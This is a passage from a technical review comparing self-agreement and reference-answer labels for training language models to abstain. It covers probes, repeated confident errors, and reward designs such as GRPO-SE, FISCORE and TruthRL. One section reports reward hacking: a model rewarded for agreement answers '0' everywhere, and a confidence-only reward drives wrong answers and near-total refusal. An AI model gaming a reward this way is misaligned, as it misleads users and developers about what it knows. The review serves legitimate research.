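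Correctness probes may transfer poorly largely because they are trained on one dataset at a time. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. These probes classified right and wrong answers supplied by the researchers, which is easier to control than judging a model's own answers. If the finding also holds in Kossen and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of entropy probes there could shrink for a developer who has reference answers in several subjects, but it would remain useful to one who has them in only one subject.

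### Is self-agreement easier to learn?

Kossen and colleagues' main explanation for the better transfer is that semantic entropy, unlike correctness, is a property of the model. Several of their other results suggest that hidden states contain it. Their probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and worked nearly as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. They also gave Llama-2-7B the passages that contain the answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages, which makes it less likely that the probe was merely detecting hard topics.

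*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) adds indirect support by comparing different inputs to a probe. It finds that raw hidden states lose much of their advantage on new datasets, while several measures of the model's output probabilities and their spread hold up better. Signals of uncertainty seem to transfer to new subjects better than the other information a probe finds in the hidden states.

None of this makes self-agreement the right thing to predict. Suppose that on a new subject, the self-agreement label matches the gold-answer label on a share $a$ of questions, and a trained model predicts the self-agreement label correctly on a share $p$. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the model's predictions match the gold-answer label on a share

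$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

of questions. Take $p = 0.9$, and compare this model with one that learned from gold-answer labels and predicts them correctly only 75% of the time on the new subject. If $a$ is 0.85, learning from self-agreement gives 78% and wins. If $a$ is 0.80, it gives 74% and loses, even though its label was far easier to learn. The numbers are invented, but they show why a high $p$ is not enough.

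How well self-agreement matches correctness varies a good deal between models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy computed from sampled answers with a correctness probe on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral-8B (0.823 against 0.750). The two tied at 0.752 for Gemma-3-4B, and the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844). A probe that learned to reproduce semantic entropy perfectly would only match semantic entropy's AUROC, so for Qwen3-4B it would still do worse than the correctness probe, at least on the dataset used for training. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy near zero, and the correctness probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk score.

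The mismatch is worst where a model has learned a common falsehood. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Correctness probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on the same questions across 11 models, but they lost their advantage over semantic entropy on ordinary question-answering datasets. Self-agreement therefore looks like a reasonable label for a new subject if the model's errors there are mostly guesses, but a poor one if they are mostly misconceptions. A developer with no reference answers in that subject has little way of telling which.

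It is also uncertain whether ease of learning helps in refusal tuning as it does with probes. Some evidence comes from Probe-Tuning, a method in *Purging the Gray Zone*. An and colleagues trained a correctness probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then used its predictions, in place of the actual results, to label other questions for fine-tuning. These labels are computed directly from the model's hidden states, so if being internal makes a label transfer, Probe-Tuning should beat R-Tuning on new subjects. Across two models, two versions of the probe and three unfamiliar datasets, its combined F1 was higher than R-Tuning's in six comparisons, lower in five and equal in one.

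Leaving out doubtful questions did help. When the same researchers kept only the quarter of questions on which the probe was most confident, the score was higher than R-Tuning's in all twelve comparisons. A simpler filter samples ten answers to each question, checks them against the reference answer, and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. With Qwen3-8B, this filter raised R-Tuning's score by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. Some of the difficulty in learning from reference-answer labels may therefore come from questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and a developer can remove those without giving up reference answers.

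### Detecting an error and refusing to make it

A probe only estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. To build a system that abstains, a developer has to choose a cutoff and withhold the answers that score above it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a good AUROC on a new subject even if its old cutoff would now block nearly everything. The probe experiments therefore could not have shown the large drop in coverage that was the main problem in An and Xu's results. An and Xu's scores also cannot show whether semantic entropy labels would have ranked questions better if both models had answered the same number.

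Choosing the cutoff can be difficult even on familiar questions. Phillips and colleagues set cutoffs on BioASQ questions to keep the error rate of Ministral-8B's answers below a chosen target. When they used entropy alone, the actual error rate stayed well above strict targets because too many of the most confident answers were wrong. Adding a correctness probe brought the error rate much closer to the target, but this again required reference answers.

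With a probe, the developer can at least move the cutoff if the system refuses too often on a new subject. An and Xu's supervised models write "I don't know" as ordinary text, so they have no ready-made cutoff to adjust. If one refuses half the questions it could answer, the developer would probably have to change the prompt or retrain it.

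## Which mistakes does each kind of label make?

Labels from self-agreement are wrong when a model keeps repeating a false answer. A reference answer produces a wrong label when a lucky guess matches it or a right answer fails to match it. Checking several samples with a good judge removes most of the lucky guesses and many of the failed matches. Repeated errors are harder to remove because extra samples from the same model repeat them.

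### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors directly. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and drew fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all fifteen samples had the same meaning as it. (At SE-Tuning's temperature of 1.0 the samples would vary more, so fewer errors would qualify.)

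The test used TriviaQA and SciQ and covered nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, while other errors fell sharply. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but self-agreement misses a larger share of them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, give figures that allow a rough estimate of how common these errors are. They put 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and chat. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 9.3% of the questions got a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The researchers then drew ten new samples for each of these confident errors, and 68.4% of the errors came back identical every time. If that share is similar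 for all five models, they repeat a confident error on about 2% to 6% of all questions. The full rate of self-consistent errors is probably higher, since a model can also repeat an answer that has a somewhat lower probability. (The 36% of questions in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* counts unflagged errors whether or not the model repeats them.)

Tan and colleagues also used AUROC to test how well several signals separate right answers from wrong ones, scoring self-consistent errors and other errors separately. A score below 0.5, the level of chance, means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. The averages below cover four models and both datasets.

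| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, self-consistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, other errors | Average, self-consistent errors | Average, other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
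| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy scores low on self-consistent errors almost entirely because these errors have zero entropy by definition. No correct answer can have lower entropy, so semantic entropy can score above 0.5 only through chance differences between one set of samples and another.

In the other rows, average token probability, the signal that Asaria and colleagues used for their labels, is only a little better than chance on these errors. The correctness probe, which is trained on reference answers, does much better, so the hidden states it uses must contain some information about these errors that the samples lack. On a new dataset, the probe's average falls from 0.81 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 on others. Reference answers therefore help detect some errors that self-agreement misses,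 but fewer of them on unfamiliar questions.

Even the in-domain figure may overstate how well refusal tuning would handle self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained this probe on sets in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error. R-Tuning's "abstain" questions mix these errors with ordinary ones, so a model may learn less about the self-consistent ones.

The overall damage to self-agreement depends on how many of a model's errors are self-consistent. If that share is $w$, and semantic entropy has an AUROC of $A_{sc}$ on self-consistent errors and $A_{other}$ on the rest, its AUROC over all errors is

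$$w A_{sc} + (1-w) A_{other}$$

If 20% of a model's errors are self-consistent, the SciQ scores for Llama-3.1-8B give an AUROC of 0.80. If a larger model makes the same number of self-consistent errors but only a quarter as many others, the share rises to 50% and the AUROC falls to 0.67. These shares are invented, but Tan and colleagues found errors moving in this direction.

### What training does with a repeated error

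SE-Tuning trains a model to repeat the errors it makes consistently, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Asaria and colleagues' method does the same with confident errors. They limit their claim about calibration to the questions on which the model learns to abstain.

The direct effect of such an example is probably small. If the model already gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, the training loss on that target is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, which leaves little to adjust. If the target had been "I don't know", and the model gave that a probability of perhaps 0.001, the loss would have been 6.9. The wrong label therefore does harm mainly because the model misses this large correction. It also adds one more example in which high confidence leads to an answer.

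A gold-answer label does supply the correction. But to refuse other misconceptions that were not in its training data, the model needs a cue that distinguishes "Sydney" from "Paris", and the probe results suggest that this cue is fairly weak. If the model can't find it, training it to refuse questions on which it is confidently wrong could also make it refuse questions on which it is confidently right. None of the experiments that trained models with each kind of label scored self-consistent errors separately, so it isn't known how many of these errors gold-answer labels prevent or how many correct answers they turn into refusals.

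### Where repeated errors are most common

Instruction tuning seems to make wrong answers much more uniform. Huang and colleagues compared five instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. In Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Some counts differ between the paper's tables (the Mistral-7B base model has 97 such errors in one and 63 in another), but all the tables show a large rise.

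The researchers also followed one Llama model through the published stages of its training. It made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The chat format explains part of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, but most of the increase seems to come from the training. Three instruction-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models when the prompt was a bare question.

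Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The 0.51 probably describes only the answers that a model gives with high confidence. If so, self-agreement is close to useless on those answers. The figure is hard to believe for all answers, because confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, and Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked well on errors that vary between samples.

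Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning-U on base models, whose wrong answers probably varied more across samples than a chat model's would. Its lead over R-Tuning on ParaRel might therefore shrink or disappear on a chat model.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same parameters in both modes. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems.

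In the same experiment, however, turning reasoning on reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. With a reasoning model, a self-agreement rule therefore has fewer wrong answers to label, but it is more likely to label each of them as known.

Agreement is especially doubtful evidence of a correct answer on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. This supports the suspicion that a similar preference weakened R-Tuning-U on MMLU.

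Self-agreement fails most clearly on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, where correctness probes do well, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy on four models. When they asked Qwen2-7B whether its own answers were true, its AUROC was also low on TruthfulQA, at 0.48, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets. The model can judge its answers well when its errors are guesses, but it tends to rate falsehoods it has learned as true.

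A model can repeat a wrong answer even when the prompt changes, so a labeler who varies the prompt may still miss some errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They reordered the options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the question, and counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most wrong answers on TruthfulQA stayed the same across prompts, while many on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changed.

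The distinction matters in one of their medical examples, a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its choice of drug when the options were reordered, which would at least warn a user who asked twice. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

Drawing more samples from the same prompt is unlikely to help either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated how often wrong answers would agree if a model had a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question and drew every sample independently. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement. A hundred samples would then measure the model's preference more precisely than ten, but would not reveal that the preferred answer is wrong.

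### Lucky guesses and half-known answers

R-Tuning checks only one prediction per question, so it labels a lucky guess "answer". This is easiest to see with four-option questions. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, and is right on a share $a$ of the questions. Lucky guesses then account for $(1-a)/3$ of all questions, and the share of "answer" labels that are due to luck is

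$$\frac{1-a}{3a}$$

LLaMA-13B got about 41% of its MMLU questions right in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, 47% of its "answer" labels would come from lucky guesses. That estimate is rough, because a real model can often rule out an option or two. With this model, R-Tuning, which uses reference answers, also had its largest leads over R-Tuning-U, which uses self-agreement. Either the lucky labels did less harm than expected from their number, or the self-agreement labels had worse problems.

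Random guesses are rarely right when the model has to write a name or a date. With such questions, a more common problem is that the model half knows a fact, and gives the right answer to one wording or in one sample but a wrong answer in the next. Ganesh and colleagues measured how often this happens, although again only for multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of questions got a right answer that was consistent across prompts, so between a fifth and a half of the right answers depended on the prompt.

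Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often their answers change with the prompt. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right. When the prompt changed, the Llama 2 model changed its answer on about 60% of questions, and the Llama 3 model on 31%. A rule that checks one answer per question against the reference answer would give the two models about the same number of "answer" labels, but those labels would be much less reliable for the Llama 2 model.

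A single correct answer doesn't show whether the model guessed or partly knew the fact. Sampling more answers doesn't separate the two cases either, because in both the model gives the correct answer only some of the time. The better label for these cases depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

Averaging accuracy over several samples lets the labeler make that choice deliberately. The next table shows the probability that a question is labeled "answer" for three levels of true accuracy and four gold-answer rules, if the samples are independent.

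| Chance that one sample is right | One sample, must be right | At least one of ten right | At least six of ten right | All ten right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |

Sampling ten answers removes most of the luck from a label only if the threshold is high enough. Yang and colleagues' rule, which needs one right answer in ten, would label a pure guess on a four-option question "answer" 94% of the time, compared with 25% for a single check. Cheng and colleagues' rule, which needs all ten, almost never accepts a guess, but it also rejects about two thirds of the questions that the model gets right nine times in ten. A majority rule usually avoids both errors. If the model has an even chance of being right, the label still depends largely on luck, but neither label is clearly better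 for those questions.

### Right answers marked wrong

Averaging doesn't help when the matching rule or the reference is wrong, because the same error affects all ten samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that exact matching rejected "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell", and also rejected a differently written form of "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)". Another reference credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the rule rejected the model's correct answer of eight. Fixing these cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet.

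Better matching removes most of this problem, at least for short answers. Huang and colleagues accepted every alias that the Wikidata database lists for an answer, then had two annotators check 500 of the remaining confident errors. The annotators judged 493 of them (98.6%) to be real errors. Two were right answers under an unlisted name, and the other five involved borderline places or faulty extraction of the answer. A language model can also do the matching. When Tan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as a judge, it disagreed with a human on one of 300 answers. Neither check covers every kind of fault. The first looked only at confident errors, and a judge that compares answers with references will miss errors in the references.

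These faults matter especially for self-consistent errors, because a right answer that the rule rejects every time looks like one. Suppose a model gives stable right answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and makes 40 self-consistent errors. If the rule rejects 3% of the stable right answers, it adds 18 false errors to the 40 real ones, so almost a third of the apparent self-consistent errors are actually right answers. The self-agreement label would be correct on those 18 questions and the gold-answer label would be wrong. The effect should be small, though, if the matching is as careful as that of Huang and colleagues.

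References also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a model to find questions whose answers can change over time, then searched the web for current answers. Such questions made up 2.2% of TriviaQA and 10.2% of Natural Questions. By July 2025, the references no longer matched the search results for 37% of these questions in TriviaQA and 24% in Natural Questions, or about 0.8% and 2.5% of each full dataset. These estimates are rough because human reviewers found about a tenth of the retrieved answers inaccurate.

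An outdated reference causes a wrong "abstain" label only if the model gives the current answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Tjandra and colleagues used, this happened on about 0.25% of all TriviaQA questions and 1% of Natural Questions. If the model gives the same outdated answer as the reference, a gold-answer rule labels the question "answer", and so does a self-agreement rule if the model is consistent. Outdated references do more damage with R-Tuning's targets, because the model trains on the outdated reference even if it had the current answer.

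On these two datasets, outdated references therefore seem to harm gold-answer labels less than repeated errors harm self-agreement labels. Self-agreement labels don't depend on references or on matching answers to them, but mistakes in grouping answers by meaning add some noise.

### Checking answers with a second model

A second model can help catch some self-consistent errors without reference answers. If two models have learned different falsehoods, a question on which they disagree is suspect even when each model is consistent with itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

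As an invented example, suppose a model gives consistent answers to 1,000 questions and is wrong on 100 of them. A second model gives the same answer on ten of the questions the first got wrong and 800 of the 900 it got right. If the labeler marks a question "answer" only when the two models agree, the share of "answer" labels that are wrong falls from 10% to 1.2%. However, 100 questions that the first model answered correctly are then labeled "abstain".

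The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and the second model was five times the size of the first. It also leaves out cases where the larger model gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples. Labels from self-agreement would miss some of those errors too.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues put the paper's overall figure at 60%. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the remedy may weaken as models improve. The 60% is compatible with the 9.6% because it covers only questions that both models get wrong, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model gets right.

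Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 models judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

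In one version of the test, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared errors differed only slightly, with both models accepting 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgments from their hidden states, mixed pairs shared slightly more errors than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

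The formula shows why accuracy matters more than lowering the correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%. Cross-checking should work better on free-text answers, such as names, because two models can give different wrong answers. On these true-or-false judgments, two models that are both wrong must agree.

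Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a second model's hidden states to their correctness probe. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3B model raised it to 0.836 with Qwen and 0.845 with Llama. Adding a model of 70 to 72 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama. Using Llama instead of Qwen therefore added about 0.01, while using the larger model instead of the 3B one added about 0.03.

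In tests by Tan and colleagues, the second model raised the probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, averaged over four models and two datasets. When the probe had trained on the other dataset, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. But these probes learned from reference answers. Tan and colleagues did not test whether agreement between two models could detect these errors by itself, or train a model to refuse using labels based on that agreement. Without reference answers, developers of the strongest models would also lack the best kind of second model, which is one more accurate than their own.

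## What changes when the label becomes a reward?

In the experiments so far, the labels stayed fixed while the model changed. SE-Tuning, for example, measures self-agreement once, before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, a rule gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable. The model can't change a reference answer, but if the rule rewards self-agreement, it can get higher rewards by changing how much its answers agree, even if they become no more accurate.

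*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for giving the most common answer among its own samples. Late in training, the model answered "0" to both a chemistry question about a sugar solution and a physics question about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning contained the right answer both times, but every sample ended in "0", so every sample earned the full reward.

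Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model samples a group of responses to each question and each response competes with the others. A response with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and responses with negative scores less probable. If all the responses earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing.

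### Semantic entropy labels with reinforcement learning

An and Xu's GRPO-SE keeps the semantic entropy labels of SE-Tuning but replaces supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. On TriviaQA, after training on ParaRel, the combined score $F1_{rel}$ rose from 47.7 to 65.0 for Llama and from 45.4 to 72.0 for Qwen. The score rose in all six out-of-domain comparisons, from an average of 44.2 to 60.0. On ParaRel itself, the score changed little, falling 2.7 points for Llama and rising 2.5 for Qwen.

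Nearly all of the out-of-domain gain came from the model refusing fewer questions it could answer. The average $F1_{ans}$ rose from 36 to 61, while $F1_{abs}$ rose only from 63 to 64. On TriviaQA, Llama answered 47% of the questions correctly after GRPO-SE, compared with 24% after SE-Tuning and 68% before any tuning. An and Xu note that GRPO-SE also hallucinated more than SE-Tuning on unfamiliar datasets, but they measure wrong answers as a share of all questions, which penalizes a model that answers more of them.

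The supervised and GRPO models also differed in output format. The supervised models wrote "I don't know" in place of an answer, while the GRPO models always wrote an answer and then added "sure" or "unsure". An and Xu counted "unsure" as a refusal. Judging an answer it has already written may be easier for a model than deciding whether to attempt one. In untuned models, the "sure" or "unsure" format didn't help on average (the out-of-domain score was 43.0, compared with 46.1 for "I don't know"), but the format could matter more after training.

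It is also unclear whether GRPO-SE was trained without reference answers. An and Xu's appendix gives the general GRPO objective but no formula for this reward. They say only that GRPO-SE used the same processed data as SE-Tuning. In that data, the questions marked "answer" seem to have kept their reference answers as targets, unlike in the original SE-Tuning. The result is therefore good evidence that semantic entropy labels can work much better on new subjects than the SE-Tuning results suggested, but weak evidence that they can do so without reference answers. An and Xu also trained no GRPO model on gold-answer labels, so their experiment can't show which label is better for reinforcement learning.

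### Paying for agreement during training

An and Xu's main method, FISCORE, measures agreement again each time the model samples responses to a question. The model gives ten responses, and DeBERTa groups their answers by meaning. A response earns a confidence reward of 1 if it says "sure" and its answer is in a group of at least five, or if it says "unsure" and its answer is in a smaller group. Otherwise it earns 0.

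A model can earn this reward on every question, whether or not its answers are correct. It can give the same wrong answer ten times and output "sure", or give ten different answers and output "unsure". An and Xu were worried about the first case, so they added an accuracy reward for matching the reference answer. When they trained Qwen without it, the model refused almost every question. On TriviaQA, its $F1_{abs}$ was high and its $F1_{ans}$ was close to zero. They attribute this to the rewards the model earned for low-confidence wrong answers.

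This can happen even on a question the model knows. Suppose the model has learned to say "unsure" about everything. When asked ten times for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra" six times and names four other cities once each.

| Response | Confidence reward alone | Score $A_i$ | With accuracy reward of 4 | Score $A_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra", unsure (six times) | 0 | −0.82 | 4 | +0.82 |
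| Another city, unsure (once each) | 1 | +1.22 | 1 | −1.22 |

With the confidence reward alone, training makes "Canberra" less probable and the wrong cities more probable. A response with "Canberra" and "sure" would also earn the reward, but GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and this model no longer outputs "sure". Once no answer appears five times among the ten responses, all ten earn the full reward and the question no longer affects training. Adding the accuracy reward reverses the direction of training, so the right answer becomes more probable again.

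The choice of training questions may have helped start the habit. An and Xu removed questions with an entropy below 1, partly because they feared that the model would otherwise abstain too rarely. On each remaining question, at most six of the ten initial samples agreed, so "unsure" was the rewarded word for at least four samples and sometimes for all ten.

The full method depends heavily on reference answers. Its accuracy reward has a weight of 4, compared with 1 for confidence and 2 for correct formatting, so a correctly formatted response can receive up to four times as much reward for a correct answer as for a correct judgment of self-agreement. The table compares FISCORE with GRPO-SE.

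| Model and test questions | $F1_{rel}$, GRPO-SE | $F1_{rel}$, FISCORE | Right answers, untuned | Right answers, GRPO-SE | Right answers, FISCORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ParaRel (in-domain) | 73.9 | 74.3 | 48.8% | 35.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 65.0 | 70.8 | 68.4% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 49.5 | 61.3 | 37.1% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama, SciQ | 57.0 | 62.3 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
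| Qwen, ParaRel (in-domain) | 79.0 | 76.6 | 44.1% | 31.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 72.0 | 81.1 | 51.7% | 41.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 55.3 | 66.8 | 27.6% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen, SciQ | 61.0 | 64.6 | 68.8% | 57.3% | 58.0% |

FISCORE has the higher $F1_{rel}$ in all six out-of-domain tests. An and Xu credit this to judging each answer by its own group. But if GRPO-SE had no accuracy reward, or a weaker one, that could explain much of the lead. On ParaRel, FISCORE gave more right answers than the untuned model, which suggests that it learned from the reference answers as well as learning when to refuse. (R-Tuning still had the best $F1_{rel}$ there.)

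### A reward from reference answers alone

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward that doesn't involve self-agreement: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, answering is better than refusing only if $p$ is above 0.5. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, the threshold becomes $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.75 for a penalty of 3. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that these thresholds describe an ideal model, and that a real one may misjudge its chances or generalize badly.

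With GRPO, a refusal gets a positive score when the group has more wrong answers than right ones and a negative score when it has more right ones, so the pressure to refuse can change as the model learns. Wei and colleagues found that an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for either an error or a refusal quickly drove refusals to nearly zero.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several facts. The table covers tests without retrieved documents. "Untuned" models had a prompt that allowed them to say "I don't know". Wei and colleagues report hallucinations as a share of all questions, and the last column converts them to a share of answered questions.

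| Model and test questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Untuned | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60% |
| | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of the other three | Untuned | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% | 65% |
| | R-Tuning | 17.9% | 31.5% | 50.7% | 64% |
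| | TruthRL | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | Untuned | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | 61% |
| | R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 60% |
| | TruthRL | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of the other three | Untuned | 20.1% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 77% |
| | R-Tuning | 8.3% | 7.7% | 84.0% | 48% |
| | TruthRL | 16.5% | 14.3% | 69.1% | 46% |

After training with either R-Tuning or TruthRL, Llama answered nearly the same share of questions on the three unfamiliar datasets, about half. Of those answers, 64% were wrong after R-Tuning and 44% after TruthRL. Both methods used reference answers, so the source of the labels can't explain the gap.

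Other differences between R-Tuning and TruthRL might explain the gap in their results. This version of R-Tuning marked a question "abstain" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, a far more lenient rule than the standard recipe. It also trained on bare reference answers, while TruthRL let the model reason before answering. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the model's own reasoning with the same lenient rule, Llama still answered an average of 57% of all questions wrong, compared with 21% with TruthRL.

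They also tested Llama on GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems very different from the training questions. The untuned model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it solved only 2.4% and refused 91.3%, while after TruthRL it solved 84.6% and refused 2.7%. Training on bare answers probably explains part of the drop under R-Tuning, since ordinary fine-tuning without refusals also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%. Even so, TruthRL avoided the loss of coverage that supervised refusal tuning caused on new subjects in An and Xu's experiment.

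Sampling new responses during training seems to help even when the source of the correctness labels stays the same. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, again built from reference answers. Given retrieved documents, the model answered 43.7% of CRAG questions wrongly. Rebuilding the pairs after each round lowered this to 29.5% in the best round, and TruthRL, which samples continuously, reached 19.4%. Some of GRPO-SE's lead over SE-Tuning may also come from sampling new responses during training.

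### How a gold-answer reward can fail

Training with reference answers still requires an accurate judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based checker, the trained model refused about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. If a checker accepts only a share $m$ of right answers, the expected reward for answering falls to $2pm - 1$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. With $m$ at 0.7, the model needs about a 71% chance of being right before answering is worthwhile. In supervised refusal tuning, the same checker would wrongly label some questions "abstain", and in reinforcement learning it can also penalize the model each time it tries to answer them.

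The reward for a refusal also matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied that reward while training two models on multiple-choice medical questions. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1.

| Reward for a refusal | Granite-3.3-2B, refused | Qwen-3-4B, refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

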